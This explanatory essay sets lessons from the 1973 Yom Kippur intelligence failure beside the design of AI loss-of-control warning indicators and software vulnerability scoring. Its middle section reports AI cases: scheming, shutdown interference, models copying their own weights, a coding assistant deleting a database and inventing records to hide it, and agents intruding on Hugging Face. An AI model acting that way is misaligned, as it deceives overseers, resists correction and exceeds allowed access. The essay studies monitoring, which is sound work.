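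The error did so much damage because Israel's defence depended on warning. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the failure, 80% of the army were reservists, and calling them up required at least two days' notice. In 1972 military intelligence had promised in writing that five or six days' notice was much more likely. But it warned the army at about 4.30 a.m. on the day of the attack, and predicted that the attack would begin at 6 p.m. Commanders thought they had thirteen and a half hours, when they had nine and a half.

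### The Conception

The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the failure, put much of the blame on an assumption known as "the Conception". It had two premises:

1. Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force.
2. Syria would not start a full-scale war except at the same time as Egypt.

If both were true, Israel was safe until Egypt acquired the right weapons. Tanks and troops near the border hardly mattered.

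The first premise came from Ashraf Marwan, an excellent source. He was the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser and spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, giving it Egypt's detailed war plans. He reported that President Anwar Sadat wanted long-range bombers to hit Israeli airfields and Scud missiles to deter Israel from bombing Cairo. Events seemed to confirm this. *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996) recounts that Sadat had threatened to go to war by the end of 1971 and had not done so. He then expelled his Soviet advisers, which Israeli leaders took as a sign of weakness.

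But during 1972 Sadat changed his plan. He would fight a smaller war to force negotiations, crossing the Suez Canal and holding a strip of Sinai under cover of anti-aircraft missiles. He no longer needed the bombers. Marwan reported the change after April 1973, but the analysts kept the old premise. Their second premise, that Syria would attack only if Egypt did, was correct, but analysts who felt sure Egypt would not attack used it to dismiss what they saw in Syria.

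### The false alarm of spring 1973

In April 1973 Marwan warned that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told the cabinet that this was very unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, disagreed and ordered a partial mobilisation. No attack came, and critics called the mobilisation costly and unnecessary.

Zeira's success earned him more trust than it should have. If one war scare in ten leads to war, an analyst who always predicts peace will be right nine times in ten without knowing anything. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) quotes a British Foreign Office researcher who reputedly denied every prediction of war between 1903 and 1950 and was "only wrong twice". That would make him right in about 96% of those years, even though he missed both wars.

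It is also hard to know whether an alarm was false. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, pointed out that an attacker may cancel a plan because the defender is ready, which makes a correct warning look wrong. That may not have happened in May, since Chorev writes that the crisis was not part of Sadat's plan.

Either way, the episode made a second alarm harder to raise. Betts reports, on the word of the scholar Michael Handel, that Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively with intelligence officers. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, whom Chorev cites, believes that Zeira became more concerned with avoiding another expensive alert than with warning of war. One expensive false alarm was enough to cause *false-alarm fatigue* here, because it damaged the reputation of the person who had acted on it. People usually describe this fatigue as the result of many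 false alarms, like those that Axelsson thought would lead a guard to ignore them.

Egypt left artillery, anti-aircraft missiles and bridging equipment near the canal when its spring exercise ended, so its next build-up would need fewer visible movements.

### Eleven days of explanations

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel to warn the prime minister, Golda Meir. Brookings' account of the following days shows how officials explained away one sign after another:

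| Date | What Israel learned | How officials explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Hussein said that Syria was in position to attack and that Egypt would probably cooperate | Too vague, and probably guesswork |
| 30 September | The CIA passed on a report that five Syrian divisions were ready to attack | Alarmist |
| 1 October | Egypt called up reserves, cancelled leave and moved ammunition to the canal | An exercise |
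| 3 October | Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from 2 | Syrian fear of an Israeli attack after an air battle in September |
| 5 October | Soviet aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers | No good explanation, but the estimate remained "low" |

Most of these explanations were plausible one at a time, but judging each sign separately can hide a large combined risk. Suppose an analyst starts by estimating a 1% chance of war, and each of five signs is three times as likely to appear before a war as at other times. Any one sign raises the chance to only about 3%, but all five together raise it to 71% if they are independent.

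The signs were not independent, because a large exercise involves reservists, ammunition and troop movements all at once. If the exercise was real, these signs together gave little more evidence of war than any one of them alone. This made an exercise good cover. Even most of the soldiers believed in it. When Israel later questioned 4,000 prisoners, only one had known on 3 October that war would begin on the 6th. The Soviet evacuation was different because an exercise gave the Soviets no reason to send families home. If such an evacuation was 50 times as likely before a war as at other times, it alone should have raised a 1% chance of war to about a third.

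Zeira testified that the evacuation troubled him, but he did not abandon the Conception. That night Marwan met the head of the Mossad in London. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* reproduces the resulting message, in which Marwan put the chance of an attack the next day at 99%. He added that the Egyptians were surprised by Israel's lack of response and wondered whether the Israelis were confident of winning or didn't understand what was happening.

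### Whose failure it was

The commission placed primary responsibility on Zeira and his head of research, Aryeh Shalev. It also recommended removing Elazar, but found that Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, bore no direct personal responsibility because they had followed professional advice. Critics soon objected, as JTA's *Agranat Report Seen As Whitewash of the Political Establishment* records. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* reports that Elazar maintained he would have mobilised sooner if he had received more of the information.

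Later writers disagree about how much intelligence was to blame. *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (Oren, 2022) argues that the commission protected the politicians. Oren thinks Meir and Dayan believed that acting on the warnings would be worse than waiting, especially three weeks before an election, and that the army could easily repel an invasion anyway. *The Yom Kippur War* (Hacohen, 2020) argues that blaming intelligence allowed senior commanders to hide how badly they had prepared the army. Brookings blames ministers, generals and analysts alike for sharing a low opinion of Arab armies and repeatedly confirming it to one another.

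These accounts are largely compatible. The commission itself found that the army, relying on the promise of advance warning, had no detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts with its regular forces alone. Even if analysts had read the evidence perfectly on 5 October, the army would not have had time to make one.

### What more analysts could have fixed

*Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941, uses "signals" only for clues that pointed to the real danger and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. She argued that American officials had plenty of signals but could not easily pick them out until the attack had shown which ones mattered. This distinction only partly fits 1973. Egypt's exercise created a great deal of noise, but Israeli analysts also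 treated clear warnings as noise because of what they already believed.

Part of the trouble was that Israel was watching the wrong things. Analysts waited for bombers that Sadat no longer needed. Zeira also left secret listening devices in Egypt switched off for most of the crisis, although he later testified that they were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong. Ministers heard of no alarming intercepts and were reassured. Bar-Joseph, whose research The Wilson Quarterly (2014) summarises, thinks Zeira's reasons may never be fully known. Extra staff can correct this kind of fault if someone assigns them to the neglected source, and they could also help a developer that has left a whole channel out of its risk assessment.

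Extra analysts are much less useful when the problem is that analysts are looking at the right evidence but misreading it. Zeira refused to call up more analysts on 1 October, but new arrivals would have worked for the same superiors and probably started from the same assumption. Israel already had people who read the evidence correctly. Zusia Keniezer, the officer responsible for Jordan, told Shalev that Hussein was predicting war with both Egypt and Syria, and Shalev called him an alarmist. Declassified testimony described in Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* shows that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack.

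Adding analysts cannot make a leader act. The commission held that Elazar already had enough information at the start of the week to recommend partial mobilisation, and that he should have recommended extensive mobilisation on 5 October even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. If being caught unprepared does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary mobilisation, and mobilising would prevent that harm, a 2% chance of war is enough to justify it. An estimate of "low probability" therefore did not settle whether Meir should mobilise. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted by SKMurphy, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often cannot act until they are sure the occasion has come, and by then it is usually too late.

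Dayan thought war unlikely, but after Hussein's warning he still began sending another armoured brigade to the Golan, which eventually doubled the number of tanks there. Israel had only 177 against Syria's 1,400, yet Brookings credits the move with saving the Israeli position. The northern commander had also been worried. According to JTA's *Segment of Agranat Committee Report Released*, the commission's final report found that the attack surprised his forces less than those in the south.

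### Why every remedy has a cost

Betts argued that reorganisation cannot eliminate such failures, because evidence will always be ambiguous, reforms fade, and leaders often hear a correct warning and dismiss it. The usual remedies also create new problems. Showing leaders more raw reports could correct the mistake of 1973, when they trusted finished assessments and disregarded raw reports that contradicted them, but it risks the opposite mistake. In the 1974 Cyprus crisis, American officials concentrated on the latest raw reports at the expense of careful analysis. Giving rival experts an equal hearing strengthens bad arguments as well as good ones, and leaves leaders who are not experts to choose between them. It also takes time, and even as a junior member of the US National Security Council staff, Betts had never been able to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

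A country cannot always assume the worst, either. Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised indefinitely, and after 1973 its analysts were sometimes too suspicious. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin making peace, military intelligence still thought he might be planning a deception.

*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes the resulting paradox that accurate signals always exist before a major failure, but failures remain inevitable. They could still become less frequent or less damaging. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials, concludes that methods from decision science can improve judgement on a large scale, although Betts was sceptical about training people to think better. Better-calibrated officials might at least have asked whether "low" meant 1% or 20%.

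### Three remedies in practice

*Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974), the fuller English text of the commission's report, records that nobody disagreed when Shalev played down the danger of war at Meir's meeting on 3 October. The commission's main proposal was to end military intelligence's monopoly on assessment, and it wanted the Mossad and the foreign ministry to produce their own assessments.

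Two units that each miss 30% of attacks will both miss only 9% if their errors are independent, but may both miss the same 30% if they share an assumption. American intelligence was in effect a second unit in 1973, and it adopted the Israeli view. James Schlesinger, the US defence secretary, later summed up the American attitude as "the Israelis know best". Israel's reform failed an important test in 1982, when Israel invaded Lebanon. The Mossad had grown close to a Christian militia there, and military intelligence was reluctant to challenge the Mossad's judgement. The militia went on to massacre Palestinian civilians in two refugee camps. Oren still thinks several assessments are better than one, but says they cannot ensure that leaders reach the right decision.

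After the war, military intelligence also created a department to act as devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the other analysts believed. This protects dissenters from the treatment Keniezer received, since disagreement is their job, but it also lets colleagues easily discount what they say. If leaders acted on every objection, they would face many more false alarms. The department was still operating in 2023, when Hamas's attack on 7 October again took Israel by surprise. That failure is evidence against relying on the department, but does not show that it is useless, because nobody has a count of the mistakes it has prevented.

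A third remedy is to write down in advance what evidence would make analysts abandon an assumption, much as AI researchers now draw up lists of indicators. The Conception came close to including such a condition, since it implied that analysts should think again if Egypt obtained Scuds or long-range bombers. The Soviet Union delivered Scuds in August 1973, so a written rule might have forced a review two months before the war. But Marwan reported in his last message that the new missiles were not yet operational and would play no part in the attack. If the rule had required working missiles, analysts would have had no reason under it to abandon the assumption before the war began.

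A condition based on Egypt's ability to cross the canal would have been safer. Chorev favours a similar rule for a country as vulnerable as Israel, under which an enemy's capability is enough to justify a warning, although he accepts that this means more false alarms and a high economic cost. Egypt had kept missiles and bridging equipment beside the canal since May, so it might have met such a condition all summer. Israel could not have kept its reservists mobilised for that long, but it might have managed a smaller precaution, such as keeping another regular brigade near the canal.

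## Indicator lists for loss of control over AI

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a list of seven signs that people may be losing control of their AI systems. The list adapts *indications and warning*, a method that American intelligence agencies began using in about 1948. Their first lists set out steps that the Soviet Union might take before going to war, so that analysts and the people who gathered information for them would know what to look for.

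### What an enemy has to do first

An *indicator* is something analysts decide in advance to watch for because it would suggest a danger is developing. An *indication* is an observation that the indicator has occurred. If an indicator list includes "the army calls up its reserves", a report of reservists boarding trains is an indication.

Patton's 1959 article in the CIA's journal, *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, limited indicators to major actions that the Soviets "must take" before they were ready to fight. If a step is truly necessary and collectors can see it, monitoring it gives perfect recall, because no attack can happen without it. Precision can still be low, since an army may take the same step for an exercise.

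Patton's colleagues planned lists for particular sources as well as general ones. American embassy staff in Moscow, for instance, might notice on an ordinary day that some underground stations had closed or that fire engines were missing from their usual places. Either could support a suspicion that the city was preparing for war. Analysts also used the lists to decide where to look next. When they saw part of a pattern, they asked collectors to look for the rest of it. A staff of 25 sifted the reports, and every Wednesday a Watch Committee of senior officers spent two or three hours on the most important ones. In a crisis, the committee's conclusions could reach the White House within an hour of the call to meet.

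Patton admitted that the lists often went out of date quickly and that nobody had produced a satisfactory one for missiles. He was also wary of proposals for a machine that would turn reports into a "temperature" reading of danger, because the reports were uncertain and how much weight to give each one was even less certain.

In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) drew on her 25 years as a researcher for the Watch Committee. She defined indicators more loosely, including steps that an enemy "should or may take". She wrote that even a major crisis may set off only a small fraction of the items on a full list, and that collectors will notice only a fraction of those. Analysts once sorted indicators into stages, from long-range preparations to the final hours, but dropped the stages from most lists because real crises did not follow them. For example, some of the Soviet units that invaded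 Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had deployed to the border in May. Before crushing the Hungarian revolt of 1956, the Soviet Union made all its preparations in a few days.

Grabo concluded that ticking off items on a list had never produced a warning and never would. She thought the analysts who drew up the list might benefit most, because they had to work out in detail how an enemy would prepare.

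### Seven signs and eleven cases

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, applies the method to AI. It defines *loss of control* as a hypothetical state in which an AI system goes so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, limit or undo the results.

The AI group's main source was a series of four closed meetings between April and October 2025 that brought together AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts. The group also interviewed researchers and ran two exercises in which participants acted out an AI crisis. Cold War analysts could improve their lists by studying how the Soviet army had mobilised for the invasion of Czechoslovakia, but the AI group had no past loss of control to study, so its list depends on expert judgement.

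The seven indicators appear below, with the number of documented cases the report matches to each. Some of the eleven cases count towards more than one indicator.

| Indicator | What it means | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing unapproved goals while appearing to comply | 4 |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Resisting shutdown, correction or replacement | 4 |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people | 3 |
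| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere | 2 |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | 1 |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe during use | 1 |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or help beyond what anyone approved | 0 |

The zero is odd because the report's summary describes all seven indicators as already occurring. Two of the cases would fit, but the report files them under other headings. In one test, models copied their own weights to another server. In another, GPT-4 got a freelance worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep programs out of a website.

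The cases also vary greatly in seriousness. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, then invented more than 4,000 user records that hid the loss. In another case, a program learned to play a simple video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and kept running to the right. In a third, researchers found security flaws in about 12% of a large collection of AI-written code.

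All seven indicators describe something an AI system does. But the paper also discusses a slower way to lose control, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI systems and stop supervising them. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it has given up control, even if the system is honest and obedient. An analyst working from this list would have no reason to notice this. The list could include an indicator for it, such as the share of important decisions that no person reviews.

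### Six levels and no official reading

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale for communicating the overall danger, partly modelled on Britain's terrorism threat levels. "Production" here means real use, as opposed to research or testing. In shortened form, the levels are:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
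| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or setting; signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm on a large scale |

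The paper takes no formal position on the current level, which it treats as outside its scope, and its own evidence shows how hard it would be to choose one. It matches the deleted database to three indicators: deception, scheming and self-preserving behaviour. The assistant also hid what it had done, and the loss of data was a measurable harm. This case reached Level 4 in 2025 if any one of the four Level 4 criteria is enough, but not if all four are necessary, because a single incident is not widespread. It could equally be an "isolated production incident", which belongs at Level 2.

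The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), a newsletter interview with the authors, separates Level 3 from Level 4 by another test, whether people can still reverse the situation. The assistant told its user that nobody could restore the database, but this was false, so the case stays below Level 4 by this test.

The incidents of summer 2026 raise the same problem with higher stakes. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) describes two of them. In one, an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to trick a person into running it. In the other, a group of OpenAI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions there before Hugging Face contained them. OpenAI took several days to realise its agents were responsible.

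One can argue for any level from 1 to 4. Only Level 5 is hard to defend, because the containment worked. The OpenAI agents were undergoing an evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but the systems they entered were in real use, which suggests at least Level 2. The criteria don't specify whether "production" refers to the AI system or to whatever it damages. Two similar incidents at different companies could count as the consistent pattern described in Level 3. Level 4 is also possible, because the Anthropic agent's conduct could count as deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition. These definitions overlap so much that tricking a person into helping could satisfy all three. The article reports no significant harm, but the hours Hugging Face spent on containment are presumably measurable.

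The list could remove much of this uncertainty by stating whether meeting any one criterion is enough, defining a production incident and counting each act under only one indicator. It would also need a limit on how long an incident counts. Without one, an incident from 2025 counts forever, and the level can rise but has no clear way to fall.

### What a sign is worth

Clearer criteria would not help much if the indicators themselves were poor. Grabo thought the crucial question about a possible preparation for war was how rare it was in peacetime. One can similarly test each item on the AI list by comparing how often it occurs in dangerous systems and in harmless ones.

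As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 AI systems are in use and 1% of them are dangerous. One sign appears in 80% of the dangerous systems and 40% of the harmless ones. Another appears in 20% of the dangerous systems but 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Common sign | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that show it (out of 100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless systems that show it (out of 9,900) | 3,960 | About 50 |
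| Chance that a system showing it is dangerous | About 2% | About 29% |

The common sign appears in four times as many dangerous systems as the rare one, but seeing it only raises the chance of danger from 1% to about 2%. The strength of the evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the sign's frequency in dangerous cases divided by its frequency in harmless ones, which is 2 for the common sign and 40 for the rare one. The odds of danger start at 1 to 99, and multiplying them by the ratio gives 2 to 99 for the common sign and 40 to 99 for the rare one. The Soviet evacuation of families in October 1973 was a rare sign of this kind.

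If each check takes an hour, a team with 70 hours could examine every system that shows the rare sign and find 20 dangerous ones. In the same 70 hours, checking systems with the common sign would probably turn up one or two. The rare sign is absent from 80 of the 100 dangerous systems, though, so its absence lowers the chance of danger only from 1% to 0.8%. The absence of the common sign lowers it to about 0.3%, so a common sign can be more useful for ruling systems out than for choosing which ones to check.

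Nobody knows how reliably the seven AI indicators predict loss of control, but several seem likely to appear often without it. In one set of experiments, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The result is dramatic and memorable, but the public used o3 without any known loss of control, so interference in such a test is a poor predictor of which models will cause one. Clearer instructions also reduced the interference, so some of it may have come from confusion about which instruction took priority.

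Tkeshelashvili and colleagues likewise report self-preserving behaviour in tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Because this sign appears at all four companies, it can't help much in choosing among them. Insecure code is even weaker evidence of lost control, because human programmers write it too.

These behaviours may still deserve attention. Developers can try to correct them, and the first clear demonstration that a model will deceive its operator may rightly change people's view of the technology as a whole, though the hundredth changes it much less. Running the same test on successive models could also be informative if it showed interference becoming more common despite clear instructions.

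A better indicator might be a copy of a model's weights running on an unapproved server, which should almost never happen in normal operation. Investigators would still have to find out who put the copy there, because a human thief could have done it.

Intelligence analysts had similar difficulty telling one kind of danger from another. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner tested whether the Watch Committee's list, by then 123 indicators long, could distinguish among seven possibilities, including a surprise attack, a limited war and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Five experts judged how strongly each of 28 sample indicators counted for or against each possibility, on a scale from −2 to +2. The researchers then used a computer to analyse the average scores for eight of the indicators.

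The scores for limited war and guerrilla war were nearly the same, so those eight indicators barely distinguished the two. Some did help distinguish general war from smaller conflicts, including a sudden shift to softer propaganda, which might seem reassuring but could be an attempt to make the United States relax. The results reflected only the experts' opinions, and the seven possibilities did not include ordinary peacetime, so the experiment could not show which signs would cause false alarms.

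In a similar exercise for AI, experts could score the seven indicators against four explanations: an ordinary error, a badly designed test, a human attacker and a system pursuing a goal of its own. Each expert would need to make only 28 judgements. If an indicator scored about the same for all four explanations, analysts would know not to spend much time on it.

### A level does not tell an analyst where to go

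Even a well-founded severity level would be of limited help in allocating analysts' time. A single level works best when many people need to take more precautions at once, as when a terrorism alert leads hundreds of buildings to check more bags. It summarises what has already happened, but analysts need to know where their time would prevent the most harm.

Suppose a government declares Level 4 after the two summer incidents and has one analyst to spare. The analyst could read more about the Hugging Face intrusion, test a new model whose weights anyone can download, or ask smaller companies whether their agents have done anything similar. The declared level doesn't help the analyst choose, because it is the same for all three. By the rule p × Δd × h, the intrusion might well be the worst choice, because OpenAI and Hugging Face already have people working on it. The smaller companies might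 be the best choice if nobody has asked them yet.

An indicator's level also depends on how hard people look for incidents. A developer that records everything its agents do will find more incidents than one that records almost nothing.

Patton's colleagues got more direction from their lists because they used each indication to decide what to look for next. The AI list could work the same way. For example, an unexplained network connection could prompt a check for unusual access requests by the same system. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention both as ways to detect unauthorised resource acquisition, but their scale doesn't link any level to a particular check or to a person who should carry it out.

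### Choosing signs from a map of causes

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a more systematic way to choose which warning signs to watch. Experts begin with an event that worries them and list the milestones that might lead to it. They then draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to any other that it would make easier to reach. A *canary* is a milestone that has many outgoing arrows or that later milestones require.

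Cremer and Whittlestone give the use of AI to manipulate voters as one example. People who run online political campaigns might report that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a program. More convincing conversation would then be a bottleneck, and language experts could map the advances needed to achieve it. A second example is AI that matches an average adult on the abilities needed for most economically useful work. Cremer and Whittlestone took the milestones for this map from interviews with 25 experts but drew the connecting arrows themselves, so they present the map only as an illustration. One of the map's three canaries, or early warning signs, is flexible memory, which they expected to make several other abilities possible, such as continual learning.

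Unlike the seven-item list, this method gives analysts a reason to look at one thing before another. It can also give an earlier warning, because an ability usually appears before anyone sees it misused. But a canary shows only that something has become possible. Flexible memory would be as useful in a harmless assistant as in a dangerous system, so its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. It would be more useful for deciding when to start looking for rarer and more specific signs.

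The maps also go out of date, as Patton's lists did. Programs that hold fluent conversations became common within a few years, so the warning sign for voter manipulation has already appeared, and the map included no estimate of how soon harm might follow. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that some canaries may leave little time to prepare, and they warn that a good map could speed up dangerous research by showing people what to work on. Experts can also only map the causes of events they have already thought of.

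Cremer and Whittlestone would rather watch a few canaries too many than miss an important one. That is sensible if checking takes little time, but each extra canary takes hours from the others. For loss of control, experts could start by looking for bottlenecks that are also rare in normal operation. For instance, a system could keep running against its developer's wishes only on computers that the developer could not switch off, and harmless systems don't need such computers. This comes close to Patton's original idea of a step that the enemy must take, but it would not cover cases where people simply stop supervising.

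### A weekly council on AI warnings

The Oman Observer article also proposes that the government convene a weekly AI risks council to interpret the signs. Its author led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025. The council would bring together technical leaders from the main American AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near-misses and new abilities, including those of foreign models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is and what to do if it is true.

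Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against them, and the main gaps in knowledge. It would go to a single White House official with the power to order government tests, start an emergency response or take the matter to the president. In the rule for the next hour, this could increase h, the harm that a response would avert, because the official who received the warning could act on it. The list of gaps could also guide analysts better than a severity level, because each gap gives them a specific question to investigate.

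The council would resemble the Watch Committee, but the proposal includes no list of indicators, so members would have to decide each week which signs mattered. Asking for the most dangerous plausible explanation would help them avoid the complacency of 1973. But almost any odd behaviour by an AI agent has an alarming explanation, so members would also need to ask how often the same behaviour occurs when nothing is wrong. A weekly meeting could easily come too late for agents that take thousands of actions before anyone stops them, so the council would need a way to meet within the hour, as the Watch Committee could.

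The companies would help judge incidents that their own systems caused. They know those systems best, but they also have an interest in harmless explanations. Grabo found that the most accurate judgements in a crisis often came from a minority, and that bringing in more people tended to weaken warnings for the sake of agreement. The council could reduce these risks by attaching any dissent to its weekly assessment, so that the White House official would read the minority's reasons as well as the majority's conclusion.

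## Choosing which software flaws to fix first

Nobody can test a list of AI warning signs against past losses of control, because there haven't been any. But attackers *exploit* thousands of ordinary software flaws every month, meaning they use them to break into or damage systems. A security team that ranks flaws by danger can therefore find out within weeks whether its ranking was right.

The team needs a ranking because it can't fix everything. Each publicly reported flaw receives an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, so security staff call the flaw a *CVE*. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the number of new CVEs in 2026 at about 95,000 by November. To fix one, an organisation usually has to check that a patch (a corrected piece of software) doesn't break anything else, then install it on every affected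 machine. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies in which the typical company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws each month.

Most of the flaws that companies leave open do no harm, but it is hard to know which ones. Jacobs and colleagues found evidence of attempted exploitation for only 6.4% of all published CVEs over six and a half years. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said in October 2026 that most "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*.

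### Severity, likelihood and past attacks

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry standard, rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much exploitation could damage a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A score of 7 or more counts as high or critical. The base score stays the same when attackers start using the flaw.

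The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone somewhere will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A computer model recalculates it daily from facts such as the flaw's age, who made the software and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS omits how much damage exploitation would do and how well a particular organisation has protected itself.

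CISA has also kept a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) since 2021. A flaw is either in the catalogue or not. CISA had added 217 entries in 2026 by November.

In the rule p × Δd × h, EPSS helps estimate p, the chance of a problem, and CVSS gives a rough idea of h, the harm. Either can mislead on its own. In November 2026 Microsoft released patches for 1,093 flaws and rated 63 of them critical. It knew of attacks on only one flaw, which it rated moderate. According to Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026), no other flaw in the release had such a low rating, so a team that started with the most severe flaws would have fixed this one last.

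A team that looks only at likelihood can make the opposite mistake. Suppose one flaw has a 50% chance of causing $10,000 of damage and another has a 2% chance of causing $1 million. The expected damage is $5,000 for the first and $20,000 for the second, but EPSS would rank the first higher.

CERT/CC, a security team at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised CVSS in 2018 and the next year released an alternative, a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The user answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether the affected system is open to the internet. The answers determine whether to leave the flaw alone, fix it at the next scheduled update, fix it sooner or fix it immediately.

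CISA took a similar approach in June 2026, when it ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. According to FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval programme for cloud services, the order uses four factors: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and the attack's technical impact. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* reports that, depending on these factors, an agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to fix a flaw or can wait for the next scheduled upgrade.

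Staff can tell from a deadline how soon to fix a flaw, which they can't tell from a score of 7.3. But thousands of flaws can share the same answers in the decision tree, and the tree doesn't rank them. This is harmless if staff can meet every deadline. If they can't, they still have to choose which flaws to fix first, like a regulator with 300 reports in one box of a risk grid.

### Checking a score against the following month

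Jacobs and colleagues tested the third version of EPSS on 192,035 CVEs published by the end of 2022. For evidence of exploitation, they used 6.4 million observations from four organisations with worldwide sensor networks, each recording that someone had tried to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day.

The model used 1,477 variables for each flaw. It was a series of decision trees, each built to reduce the errors of the trees before it. The researchers trained it on data from November 2021 to October 2022. To test it on events outside the training data, they scored every flaw as it stood on 1 December 2022, then checked which ones attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days.

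They judged each rule by three measures. *Effort* is the share of all flaws that the rule selects for fixing. *Coverage*, or recall, is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects. *Efficiency*, or precision, is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS, with the same effort | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
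| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| Everything in the KEV catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

For the same amount of work, EPSS covered nearly three times as many exploited flaws as CVSS. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more covered 82.1% of the exploited ones but meant fixing 58.1% of all CVEs, or about 110,000. Choosing flaws by EPSS gave almost the same coverage, 82%, with fixes to only 7.3% of CVEs, or just under 14,000. If a company's flaws resembled the whole list and it fixed 15.5% of them a month, it could finish the EPSS fixes within a month but would need almost four months for the CVSS ones.

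The KEV catalogue was efficient but covered very little. Attackers tried to exploit more than half of its entries that month, along with thousands of flaws that were not in it.

The comparison between CVSS and EPSS isn't perfectly even. If the researchers tested both rules on the same flaws, the share of flaws that were exploited should be the same for each. That share, calculated as effort times efficiency divided by coverage, is about 2.7% for CVSS and 4.0% for EPSS. One possible reason is that many older flaws had no official score under the current version of CVSS. Adjusting for the difference would raise the CVSS rule's efficiency from 6% to about 9%, still far below the EPSS rule's 24%.

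A larger limitation is that the test could count only what the sensors detected. They mostly watched public-facing networks and recognised only attacks that someone had programmed them to recognise. They were less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment. They also counted failed attempts, including attempts on machines that didn't have the flaw. EPSS is therefore good at predicting widespread attacks on the internet, but it may have no data on targeted ones, such as a spy using a flaw once against one ministry.

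The fifth and current version came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. The third version's 2022 score of 0.779 isn't directly comparable, because later versions also count exploitation detected through malware and on individual machines.

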